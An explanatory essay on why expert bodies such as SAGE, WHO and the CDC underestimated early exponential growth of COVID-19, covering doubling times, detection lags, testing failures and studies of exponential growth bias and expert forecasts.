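# Why expert agencies misjudge early exponential threats, and what AI monitoring bodies can learn

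## What early exponential growth looks like from inside an agency

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. Money at compound interest grows this way, and so do most new epidemics in their first weeks. Expert agencies are public bodies that assess dangers and advise or act on them, and governments pay them to notice such threats while they are still small. Several of these agencies have reacted slowly to small but quickly doubling threats, most visibly in the first months of COVID-19 in 2020. The newer bodies that monitor artificial intelligence (AI) may face the same problem.

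The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, gathers reports of outbreaks and can declare an international emergency. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the federal agency that tracks disease and issues health guidance. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a panel of experts that the British government calls together for a particular crisis. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department that tests leading AI systems and informs policymakers about their risks, according to its *About* page.

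### Doubling time, growth rate and reproduction number

Suppose a count starts at N0 and doubles every T days. After t days it stands at

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

T is the doubling time, and the exponent t/T is the number of doublings so far. With a doubling time of 3 days, 100 cases become 200 after 3 days, 400 after 6 and about 102,000 after 30. With a doubling time of 6 days, they reach 3,200 after 30 days.

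Epidemiologists often write the same curve as N0 × e^(rt), where r is the growth rate per day. Setting the two forms equal gives T = ln 2 / r. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, a growth rate of 0.231 per day means a doubling time of 3 days. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the count by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line and r is its slope.

During COVID-19 the public heard much more about a different figure, the reproduction number R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Its starting value, in a population with no immunity and ordinary habits, is called R0. R alone doesn't measure how fast an epidemic grows. Pellis, Birrell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* that R counts in generations of infection, so converting it to a daily rate requires knowing how long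 a generation lasts. If R is 2 and each infection takes three days to pass on, cases double every three days; if it takes two weeks, they double every two weeks. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that an early R0 estimate of 2.2 came from a doubling time of 7.4 days, but the same 2.2 also fitted a doubling time of about 3.5 days under different assumptions about when people infect others. R can be used to calculate the share of transmission that controls have to prevent to stop growth, which is 1 − 1/R, or half when R is 2 and three-quarters when R is 4.

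### The lag factor

An agency never sees N(t). A newly infected person takes days to feel ill and more days to reach a hospital or a test, and then the laboratory needs time as well. Call the whole delay, the detection lag, L. Today's data then describe N(t − L), and the ratio between the real count and the visible one is

N(t) / N(t − L) = 2^(t/T) / 2^((t − L)/T) = 2^(L/T)

N0 and t both cancel, so the lag factor depends only on how many doublings occur during the delay. As long as growth stays exponential, the factor is the same in the second week as in the sixth.

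The 2021 paper by Pellis and colleagues provides estimates of the delays that make up L for COVID-19. Average incubation periods in the studies it collected ranged from about 5 to 6.4 days, and UK patients took an average of roughly 5 more days to get from first symptoms to hospital. From 13 March 2020, Britain tested people with symptoms only if they went on to need hospital care, so nearly all of that time counted toward the lag. In every place the paper examined except Singapore, the two averages added up to at least 9 days, not including any wait for a test result. With L = 9 and a doubling time of 3 days, the epidemic doubles three times during the lag, and the factor is 2^3 = 8. With a doubling time of 6 days, it is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so an agency that mistakes a fast epidemic for a slow one will badly underestimate how large it already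 is, as well as how large it will become.

The lag depends on the data. One of the models that informed British policy relied mainly on deaths, which came around three weeks after infection on average. If infections double every 3 days, they double seven times in those three weeks.

| Data the agency relies on | Lag L | Lag factor, T = 3 days | Lag factor, T = 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within a day | 1 day | 1.3 | 1.1 |
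| Cases confirmed in hospital | 9 days | 8 | 2.8 |
| Deaths | 21 days | 128 | 11 |

The top row is WHO's goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance (WHO, 2026).

A long lag does little harm when growth is slow. In November 2026, more than six months after it began, an Ebola outbreak was still a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which was WHO's highest formal alarm until 2025. International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026) reported that cases had more than doubled in three months. If that growth was steady, a nine-day lag would have hidden an increase of roughly 7 to 10 per cent, so officials' figures would have been close to the truth even though the outbreak was grave.

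Undercounting is a separate error from lag, and milder in one respect, because an agency that consistently finds one infection in ten still gets the doubling time right. But the two errors multiply. If infections grow eightfold during a nine-day lag, a hundred confirmed cases mean there were a thousand infections nine days ago and there are eight thousand now. One in ten is realistic. Kucharski, Russell and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Early dynamics of transmission and control of COVID-19* that Wuhan had around ten times as many symptomatic cases in late January 2020 as the authorities had confirmed.

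There is a second delay, between acting and seeing cases slow. In both Britain and Italy, daily confirmed cases stayed on their old exponential path for about nine days after the first national measure, and in Britain they rose roughly eightfold in that time. A health service therefore has to prepare for about eight times the daily cases it can see, even if the new measure works perfectly from the first day. Doubling the number of hospital beds delays a shortage by only one doubling time, or three days. The decline is also slower than the rise. *Fitting to the UK COVID-19 outbreak* reports that London's hospital admissions doubled every 3.4 days before the first lockdown and halved every 11.5 days during it, so each doubling that a late response allowed took more than three times as long to undo.

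The benefit of a shorter lag depends on how a government uses the newer data. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that adjusts its restrictions to the latest count by a fixed rule. In the simulation, cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80 per cent, with slightly lighter restrictions on average. Real governments would not follow such a rule as consistently, so they would probably achieve a smaller reduction.

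### Why the curve looks flat, and why it later levels off

Pekar, Worobey and colleagues combined virus genomes with simulated epidemics to reconstruct how the COVID-19 virus spread before anyone had identified it (*Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, 2021). Their median estimate is that four people had the infection on 17 November 2019 and nine on 1 December. By the start of January the total in Wuhan was about a thousand. Five extra infections in a fortnight would go unnoticed in a large city, and the simulations showed no rise in hospital admissions until the middle or end of December.

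Going from nine people to a thousand takes about seven doublings. Each doubling adds as many people as the total before it, so the last one added about 500. On an ordinary chart of ten doublings, scaled to fit the latest figure, the first seven lie in the bottom eighth and look flat because of the scale.

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the slope is unreliable when case numbers are small. One crowded event or a new batch of test kits can change it for days. Early data can exaggerate growth as well as hide it. Kucharski and colleagues noted that in late January 2020 confirmed case totals sometimes appeared to double every day or so, which would have implied an absurdly high reproduction number if those points were used alone.

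No epidemic doubles for ever, and the simplest epidemic model shows why. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others when nobody is immune, γ the rate at which infected people recover, and S/N the share of the population still susceptible. The growth rate at any moment is

r = β × S/N − γ

At the start, S/N is almost 1, so r is constant and growth is exponential. As people catch the disease and recover, more contacts are with someone who can no longer catch it, and r shrinks. It reaches zero when S/N equals γ/β, which is 1/R0. If R0 is 2.5, this happens once 60 per cent of the population has been infected.

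Growth can also stop much sooner if β falls because people keep away from each other, by choice or by order. This plainly happened in Wuhan. Kucharski and colleagues estimated that R there dropped from 2.35 to 1.05 in the second half of January 2020, while nearly 95 per cent of the city was still susceptible. The estimates have wide margins of error, but a loss of 5 per cent of the susceptible population cannot cut transmission by half. If nobody changes their behaviour, growth levels off very late, and the early doublings contain almost no information about where that will happen. *Chapter 5* (2023), the modelling chapter of the UK's technical report on the pandemic, says that it is extremely difficult to predict with models when growth will turn into decline.

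### Why most small clusters come to nothing

Most small outbreaks end by themselves, which is a reason for an agency not to sound the alarm at the first sign of any rise. In the simulations by Pekar and colleagues, which used transmission rates from Wuhan before any controls, 70.3 per cent of introductions of the COVID-19 virus died out, typically after a single infection and by the eighth day. When they cut the number of human contacts by half or three-quarters, to resemble a rural community, 94.5 and 99.6 per cent died out, respectively.

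This can happen with R well above 1 because R is an average, and infected people vary widely in how many others they infect. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated that roughly 10 per cent of infected people caused about 80 per cent of onward infections. Most of the rest infect nobody, so a single introduced case usually leads to no others. Kucharski and colleagues, assuming that COVID-19 spread as unevenly as its relatives SARS and MERS, estimated that a single introduced case had a 17 to 25 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak.

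If each arrival independently has a 17 per cent chance of starting a sustained outbreak, four arrivals give a chance of 1 − 0.83^4, or about 53 per cent. This is in line with the paper's finding that the risk passes one half at four introductions. No failed outbreak in Pekar's simulations exceeded 44 infections in total. For a virus like this one, spreading without controls, it is therefore reasonable to expect a cluster of three infections to die out, but not a cluster of three hundred. If an agency finds one infection in ten and the lag factor is 8, three confirmed cases already represent about 240 infections.

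Agencies still have to be cautious about raising alarms, because treating every signal as the start of a catastrophe would mean being wrong hundreds of times a year. In the week from 29 June to 5 July 2026, WHO staff screened about 672,000 raw signals of possible health threats, examined 14 in detail, escalated 8 and verified 2 new events, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). In a week of August, they screened about 604,000, escalated 21 and again verified 2. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas, picked out 1,418 potential signals in 2024 and substantiated 92 acute events, according to its *epidemic-intelligence* page.

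### Measuring, advising, deciding and telling the public

A warning has to go through several people before it changes anything. Someone measures the threat and estimates how fast it is growing. Someone then interprets the figures, usually by comparing them with past cases, and the same doubling time can look alarming or routine depending on which cases come to mind. Advisers recommend a course of action or set out the options. Someone with the authority to spend money and restrict people's lives decides, and someone tells the public what to do.

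Britain formally separates scientific advice from decision-making. In 2020 a modelling group called SPI-M-O brought together estimates from university teams and reported to SAGE. According to its *About us* page, SAGE "does not make decisions or set policy"; it gives ministers a consensus view of the science, which they weigh against economic and social considerations. COBR, an emergency committee chaired by the prime minister or a senior minister, makes the decisions and directs the government's response, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*. WHO also advises its member states, which can follow its recommendations or ignore them. AISI likewise tests and informs, and leaves policy to others.

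Every one of these steps takes time, which adds to the detection lag in the exponent. Suppose a finding rests on nine-day-old data and just misses a weekly meeting of advisers. By the next meeting the data are 16 days old. The threat is then about 6 times as large as the data show if the doubling time is 6 days, and about 40 times as large if it is 3 days. *Chapter 5* defends the British practice of building a consensus across several models because, although it took longer, it gave much more robust results. Whether the added robustness justifies the delay depends on T, which advisers are still trying to agree on in the first weeks of an epidemic.

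## How a fast epidemic was measured as a slow one

In mid-March 2020, SAGE's working assumption was that Britain's COVID-19 epidemic was doubling every five to seven days, when it was actually doubling about every three. SAGE later published its meeting minutes, so readers can follow the error almost day by day.

### SAGE's estimates from January to March 2020

SAGE's first estimates of the epidemic's doubling time were close to the truth. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said in his evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic that SAGE put the doubling time at 3 to 4 days on 28 January and at 4 to 5 days on 3 February, when nearly all known cases were in China (Whitty, 2023). On 4 March, SAGE accepted 4.6 days as an assumption for the UK. Its estimate then got even longer, just as the virus was spreading widely in Britain.

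On 13 March, SAGE noticed that Britain had more cases than it had expected. It attributed the difference to a lag of 5 to 7 days in the data reaching the modellers (*SAGE 15 minutes*, 2020). SAGE thought Britain might therefore be further along the curve, but still on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory".

Another possible explanation was that the epidemic was growing faster than expected. On a logarithmic chart, a count above the expected line can mean that the whole line should move up, because the data are old or the epidemic began earlier than assumed, or that the line should be steeper. One high count fits both explanations. Later counts can distinguish them, because if the slope is wrong, each new count is further from the line than the last. Correcting for the lag did not test the slope, since a constant delay shifts the line sideways without changing its steepness. Britain also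 stopped testing in the community that same day, which made later counts harder to compare with earlier ones.

*Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020* (2020) gives a very uncertain estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day and adds that cases "may be doubling in number every 5-6 days". Two days later, in *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), SAGE still considered a doubling time of 5 to 7 days reasonable, while expecting the new restrictions to slow growth further.

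Those minutes of 18 March contain evidence against their own figure. SAGE noted that British cases were growing at broadly the same exponential rate as Italy's, and Italian cases had doubled about every three days before restrictions. It also recorded 1,950 confirmed cases by the afternoon of 17 March. Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE as the government's chief scientific adviser, puts the total on the morning of 12 March at 456 (*Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance*, 2023). The count therefore doubled just over twice in five or six days, or once in less than three days. With a doubling time of six days, it would have reached about 900 at most. Growing testing capacity may account for some of the difference, although the end of community testing would have slowed the count's growth.

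The modellers changed their figure first. On 20 March, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) gave a doubling time of 3 to 5 days for cases in intensive care. The group was cautious about applying this to the whole epidemic, because intensive care numbers could grow faster than infections outside hospitals if the virus was spreading among staff and vulnerable patients inside them. SAGE changed its figure at its next meeting, on 23 March. *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) gives 3 to 4 days for intensive care patients and raises the estimated reproduction number from 2.4 to between 2.6 and 2.8. On 25 March, a working group of SPI-M-O (2020) agreed that doubling time was the most important epidemiological factor in how bad the worst case would be. It chose 3.3 days, from Imperial College London's model, over the 4 days in the University of Warwick's.

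The last column of this table converts each estimate into growth over two weeks, using 2^(14/T).

| Date in 2020 | What the estimate described | Doubling time T | Growth in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Outbreak in China | 3–4 days | 11 to 25 times |
| 3 February | Outbreak in China | 4–5 days | 7 to 11 times |
| 4 March | Assumption for the UK | 4.6 days | 8 times |
| 16 March | UK cases | 5–6 days | 5 to 7 times |
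| 18 March | UK cases | 5–7 days | 4 to 7 times |
| 20 March | UK intensive care cases | 3–5 days | 7 to 25 times |
| 23 March | UK intensive care patients | 3–4 days | 11 to 25 times |
| 25 March | UK worst case for planning | 3.3 days | 19 times |

### How other countries' data exposed the error

Much of the evidence that changed SPI-M-O's mind came from Pellis and colleagues, who presented preliminary work to the group on 20 March. Their published paper used daily confirmed cases from the 18 European countries that each had more than 1,000 in total by 27 March. They fitted what is in effect a straight line on a logarithmic chart to each country's cases, nearly always over the nine days after the total reached 20, before strong restrictions could have had much effect. The doubling times ranged from 2.2 days in Switzerland to 4.3 in Poland and averaged just under 3. Britain's was 2.3 days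 by this method and 2.9 in a separate fit.

Nine days of small counts is a weak basis for an estimate in any one country, and the paper acknowledges that the results are sensitive to which days are in the window. It therefore also fits a flexible curve to the five largest epidemics, letting the growth rate change from day to day and allowing for weekly patterns in reporting. This second method gives initial doubling times between 2 and 3.5 days. In the paper's Italian data, hospital and intensive care admissions doubled every 2 to 3 days. The admissions are probably the most persuasive evidence in the analysis, because wider testing can inflate the number of confirmed cases but doesn't put more people in intensive care.

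Errors in case counts are also more likely to understate growth than to overstate it. If infections grow faster than testing capacity, a falling share of them is counted and the curve of reported cases flattens. The counts would overstate growth only if testing expanded faster than the epidemic for more than a few days, in many countries at once.

People were also changing their behaviour before the government told them to, and Whitty thinks this almost certainly affected the doubling time. Five days could therefore be a fair estimate for infections in the second half of March. But the change in behaviour doesn't justify SAGE's estimates of 16 and 18 March, because confirmed British cases kept doubling about every three days until around 22 March. Infections took nine or more days to be detected, so those cases mostly reflected infections from before mid-March.

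Experts expected a doubling time of five to seven days because that was what the best-known early studies, mostly of Wuhan, had found. Those studies had few cases, the reporting of the first cases was patchy and biased, and researchers knew little about how the disease progressed. There is little reason to think that the virus spread more slowly in China. Other analyses of Chinese data, one of them from January 2020, found short doubling times too. But some of the shorter estimates appeared only in preprints that had not yet been peer reviewed, while the longer ones came from the most established modelling groups and the most prestigious journals. Other researchers then used the longer estimates in their own models. Pellis and colleagues found that these estimates still dominated the most-cited literature a year later, and they partly blame the race to publish first.

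A three-day estimate for Britain had little chance of displacing this consensus until two teams had reached it independently. At the meeting on 20 March, modellers from Public Health England, then the national public health agency, presented their own three-day estimate, based on the few English cases and deaths available. The Manchester group also calculated that Britain was two weeks behind Italy, at the bottom of SAGE's range of two to four weeks. A journal took a month to reject the group's paper. Its reviewers in April judged the results sound but not new enough, although SAGE had accepted the three-day figure only on 23 March.

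### What a three-day doubling time meant for planning

Take the middle of SAGE's estimate for 16 March, 7,500 new infections a day, and suppose that growth continues unchecked for two weeks:

T = 5.5 days: 7,500 × 2^(14/5.5) ≈ 44,000 new infections a day

T = 3 days: 7,500 × 2^(14/3) ≈ 190,000 new infections a day

The two figures are what a planner would have had to prepare for under each assumption, and the second is more than four times the first. Neither is an estimate of what happened, because contact between people fell sharply during those two weeks.

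The comparison also favors the slower estimate by giving both the same starting point. In practice, the lag factor depends on the doubling time, T, so an error in T also distorts the estimate of today's infections. In *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023), James Annan, a climate scientist who ran his own epidemic models in 2020, assumes a 12-day delay between infection and reporting. With that delay, an adviser who revises the doubling time from five days to three immediately loses eight days of warning, because infections are already at the level the slower estimate predicted for eight days later.

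Faster growth also usually implies a higher reproduction number, and so a need for stricter controls. Annan points out that with an R0 of 2.4, the figure in Imperial College's model of 16 March, cutting contacts to 40 per cent of normal would bring R just below 1 (2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96). With an R0 of 3.2, which he suggests fits three-day doubling, the same cut leaves R at 1.28 and the epidemic still growing. His choice of 3.2 is open to argument, but SAGE's own upper estimate of 23 March, 2.8, also leaves R above 1, at 1.12.

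Forecasts for London's hospitals used the longer doubling time. In a paper of 18 March, Whitty told the prime minister that the city's normal intensive care capacity would be full in 15 days if existing measures had no effect (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). London had 800 intensive care beds, COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them, and the forecast used a doubling time of 5 to 6 days. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, which is 15 days if each takes five days and 9 days if each takes three. On 21 March, ministers heard that 15 days was the projection and 9 days the worst case.

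### When SAGE corrected itself

Vallance gave a different account of the timing. In July 2020 he told a committee of MPs that SAGE had called for the remaining measures as soon as possible because its modellers had seen the doubling time fall to three days, "instead of six or seven days". He thought this had happened on "16 or 18 March", according to the transcript quoted in Annan's *Patrick Vallance's faulty memory* (2020). His statement to the inquiry three years later similarly says that SAGE waited until 16 March, rather than recommending wider measures on 10 March, largely because it did not know on the earlier date how widely the virus had spread or "how short the doubling time had become".

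Annan objects that SAGE's own records contradict this, since its estimate of the doubling time was still 5 to 6 days on 16 March and 5 to 7 days on 18 March. He also argues that the epidemic had been growing at the same speed throughout, and that only SAGE's estimate had changed.

The documents support Annan's date for the correction. Besides the minutes, extracts from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show what the two senior advisers were telling ministers that week. Whitty gave a doubling time of 5 to 6 days on 18 March and 4 to 5 days on 20 March. On 21 March, Vallance reported the modelling group's view that it was slightly under five days. Someone at that meeting objected that deaths and intensive care cases were not doubling at that rate. If SAGE had settled on three days by 16 or 18 March, Vallance, as its chair, would hardly have told ministers on the 21st that it was nearly five.

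Vallance is right, however, that the advice became more urgent before then. On 16 March SAGE recorded that it had changed its advice on the speed of further measures, and it asked for more social distancing as soon as possible. *Sixteenth SAGE meeting* attributes the change to accumulating data, including data on how many critical care patients the health service could handle, and does not give the doubling time as a reason.

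By then, some of SAGE's members suspected that growth was faster than they had assumed. Shortly after midnight on 15 March, Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, emailed Vallance and Whitty that transmission was "growing faster than all expectation". He thought that within days there would be enough infections to overload the health service three weeks later. Three hours after Medley's email, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College wrote to urge much stricter measures and warned that the data were too poor to show how much time was left. The most likely explanation is that Vallance later conflated two events about a week apart, the alarm of 14 to 16 March and the three-day estimate that followed it. The week in between mattered because hospital projections used the agreed figure, which Medley's suspicion had not changed.

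Vallance attributes the mistake mainly to bad data. On 14 March he was still unsure how many COVID-19 patients were in intensive care. He describes SAGE as "flying blind" and adds, "I don't think we knew how blind we were". The second admission seems more important. Poor data can justify a wide range of estimates, but the range SAGE gave on 18 March did not include the true value.

### American testing found cases where the CDC expected them

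Britain at least had a rising count from which to estimate growth, but for most of February 2020 the United States had almost no count of infections caught inside the country. It had too few working tests, and the CDC's criteria directed most of them to travellers and their contacts.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's review, *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), traces the test's problems to January 2020. The CDC had a small research laboratory that studied related viruses develop the test. The laboratory had two or three scientists, an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000, and no written procedures for making test kits. On 15 January its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and eventually got about 13, some of them part-time.

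To check that the test worked, the team also needed artificial viral material, which outside manufacturers could not start making for at least two weeks. So the CDC laboratory that was already producing the test's chemical ingredients made the viral material too. It normally kept the two jobs apart to avoid contamination, and it took precautions when it combined them. The CDC then sent out kits in February before finishing quality control. Within days, some public health laboratories reported that they could not get the kits to work properly.

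The inspector general could not establish whether contamination was to blame. A CDC investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, found two faults. The test looked for three stretches of the virus's genetic code, called N1, N2 and N3. Artificial viral material had contaminated the N1 component while it was in a research laboratory for quality checks. The N3 component had a design flaw that let two of its ingredients stick together and give a positive signal with no virus present. The CDC solved the second problem by dropping N3, which the test turned out not to need. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* reports that when CDC scientists reinterpreted 2,437 specimens using only N1 and N2, every positive and negative result stayed the same.

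The CDC released a working test kit in late February, within two months of China publishing the virus's genome. The HHS Office of Inspector General credits the agency for this, and the CDC considers it faster than its earlier test kits. But between 6 and 28 February, only two states were testing independently of the CDC. If infections doubled every three days, they would have multiplied by more than 100 in those three weeks.

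The testing criteria would have hidden domestic spread even if the kits had worked. *Demographic, clinical, and epidemiologic characteristics of persons under investigation for Coronavirus Disease* (McGovern, Stenger and colleagues, 2021) reports that in January a patient generally needed a fever, symptoms in the lower airways, and either recent travel from Wuhan or close contact with a confirmed or suspected case. Of the 210 people doctors tested that month, 70 per cent had only a travel risk and another 20 per cent had been in close contact with a patient, according to *Persons Evaluated for 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (2020). The criteria left room for clinical judgement, but most testing followed them.

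In mid-February the CDC added patients with severe, unexplained respiratory illness and no known exposure to its testing criteria, but only in a footnote. On 28 February it moved them into the main criteria and extended the travel rule to Iran, Italy, Japan and South Korea. That day's health alert replaced one from 1 February (CDC, 2020). A case reported by KSL NewsRadio suggests that doctors could easily miss the footnote or read it differently from the CDC. A hospital said that a woman had waited four days for a test and a week for the result. The CDC replied that it had first heard of her on 23 February and that the existing criteria could have allowed an earlier test.

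Between 17 January and 29 February, the CDC took 2,192 calls about possible cases. McGovern and colleagues could match test results to 544 people, of whom 36 had the virus. Up to 12 February there were 15 confirmed cases, all in people who had travelled from China or been in contact with a known American case. Only 15 of the 420 people tested in that period had no known exposure, so the results were weak evidence that the epidemic was confined to travellers and their contacts.

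After 12 February, 12 of the 33 people tested without a known exposure were positive. That is more than a third, compared with about a tenth of those with one (9 of 91). The comparison is rough, because doctors had selected some of these patients for testing because they were severely ill, and from 28 February the state laboratories that had just begun testing reported only positive results to the CDC. Even so, such a high rate in a group that the original criteria had largely excluded is strong evidence that the virus had been spreading unnoticed.

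The confirmed total in this data rose from 15 on 12 February to 36 on 29 February, a doubling time of 13 or 14 days. That figure is misleading, because the share of infections that the CDC found depended on where people had caught the virus. Its early count mostly reflected the epidemic in China and the number of people travelling from there, and contained almost no information about how fast the virus was spreading inside the United States.

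## Why people and official projections underestimate compounding growth

Accurate counts alone would not have prevented underestimates in early 2020. Even when people see correct figures for something that grows exponentially, most guess far too low if they estimate its later size without calculating. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias and have measured it since the 1970s.

### Experiments on exponential growth bias

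Wagenaar and Sagaria published the best-known early experiments in 1975. They showed people an exponentially growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not improve their answers.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise those results with a short formula. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people continue it roughly as

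y = α × e^(βbx)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With a β of 0.2, people apply only a fifth of the true growth rate, so a quantity that doubles every 3 days seems to them to double every 15. Over 30 days they expect it to grow fourfold, when it actually grows about a thousandfold. As the paper's title says, seeing more of the series doesn't help.

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) reviewed one of the field's seminal studies and judged it seriously flawed, although researchers increasingly cite it. The exact value of β is therefore less certain than the direction of the error, which experiments with different designs have confirmed.

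*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans conducted in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent. They knew there were many cases but imagined the total rising in a nearly straight line. Conservatives' guesses started higher and rose more slowly than liberals' guesses.

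The other two studies tested ways to correct the error. In one, a three-sentence warning, which mentioned that US cases were doubling every three days, partly corrected the guesses. In the other, all participants read the same current count and doubling time, then estimated the count 15 days later. One group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Its final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of the group that answered in a single step.

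Both interventions also increased support for social distancing. The evidence for this is weaker than for their effect on the estimates, with p-values of about 0.02, compared with less than 0.0001 for the final estimates in the third study. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also reports that a short educational prompt reduced the bias and increased approval of restrictions.

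Lammers and colleagues suggest that instruction worked in 2020, after failing in 1975, because people were readier to understand exponential growth when it threatened them personally. A simpler explanation for the third study is that the intermediate steps made the calculation easy, since most people can double a number five times but can't guess the result of five doublings at once.

Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, showed people in many countries several weeks of real case data and asked them to predict the number of cases some weeks later. Their predicted curves bent upwards much less than the real ones. People with a stronger bias also reported taking fewer of the precautions WHO recommended, though this is only a correlation. The experiment did show that presenting the data as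 numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias.

The type of graph also affects how much people underestimate growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each made predictions from 20 figures. They underestimated most when the graph had a linear scale and the epidemic was well advanced. On a logarithmic scale, some predictions were close to the correct value. Inverting the quantity can also help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people extrapolated decreasing series much better than increasing ones, and that about a quarter of them got the numerical versions right. An agency could therefore report one infection per 64,000 people, then one per 32,000, and so on.

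### Growth rates, doubling times and time gained

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested four wordings of the same problem on 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or engineering. The students answered on 25 and 26 March 2020, while Switzerland's schools and non-essential shops were closed, and were asked not to use calculators. In the problem, a country has 974 infections, and the number grows by 26 per cent a day, or doubles every 3 days. Hand-washing and distancing would slow this to 9 per cent a day, or one doubling every 8 days.

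Each student read either the growth rates or the doubling times, and estimated either numbers of cases or how long the country would take to reach a million cases.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days of fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days of slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
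| Cases avoided in 30 days by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days gained before 1 million cases | about 50 | 60 | 50 |

Giving students doubling times instead of growth rates brought their median estimate much closer to the correct figure for fast growth, but it was still only about a quarter of that figure. Asking about days gained instead of cases avoided made a bigger difference. The share who underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease fell from 94 to 44 per cent among students given growth rates, and from 87 to 36 per cent among those given doubling times.

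The mathematics explains the improvement. The time needed to grow from N0 to N is

t = T × log2(N/N0)

Going from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings at any speed. That is 30 days if cases double every 3 days and 80 days if they double every 8, so slowing the spread gains the country 50 days. Students who see that there are ten doublings only have to multiply and subtract. The median answer was correct, but it hides a lot of individual error, and students who read growth rates tended to overestimate the time gained. Still, mistakes in both directions are less dangerous than an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction.

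Knowing about the bias gave little protection. Of the students who estimated cases, 83 per cent of those given growth rates and 91 per cent of those given doubling times thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but they made the same mistake themselves. In a second analysis of the data, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that students underestimated the benefit of slowing growth even more than their other answers implied. As a rough illustration from the table, the median answers for fast and slow growth among students given doubling times differ by 241,000 cases, yet the median estimate of cases avoided was 82,000. People may therefore undervalue an early restriction even when they have a fair idea of how bad the epidemic could become.

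### How well experts forecast COVID-19

Epidemic modellers don't extrapolate by eye, so results from students and online volunteers may not apply to them. They can still get N0 × 2^(t/T) wrong in two ways. An error of intuition is misjudging the growth that a correct doubling time implies. An error of inputs is calculating correctly from a wrong doubling time or starting count. SAGE's mistake in March 2020 was mainly an error of inputs, because its members knew the formula but used a doubling time that was too long.

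A calculator or a logarithmic chart can correct much of the first error, but neither helps with the second, a wrong doubling time. Even for the first error, *Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes arithmetic mistakes, which a calculator fixes, from conceptual ones, which it doesn't. Training doesn't always prevent errors of intuition. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of the research, cites studies that found the bias among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

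*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared forecasts from 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, nearly all made between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, some of whom had more than one role. Everyone made four forecasts for the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the true answer.

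| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Public whose range held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | about 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | about 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

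If the experts had judged their uncertainty well, about a quarter of the outcomes would have fallen outside their ranges, but between 43 and 64 per cent did, depending on the question. The experts were overconfident, but much less so than the public, and their median estimate of infections was 16 times the public's. A British survey from March 2020, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, similarly found that healthcare workers made better predictions than other people but still underestimated the pandemic's scale and duration.

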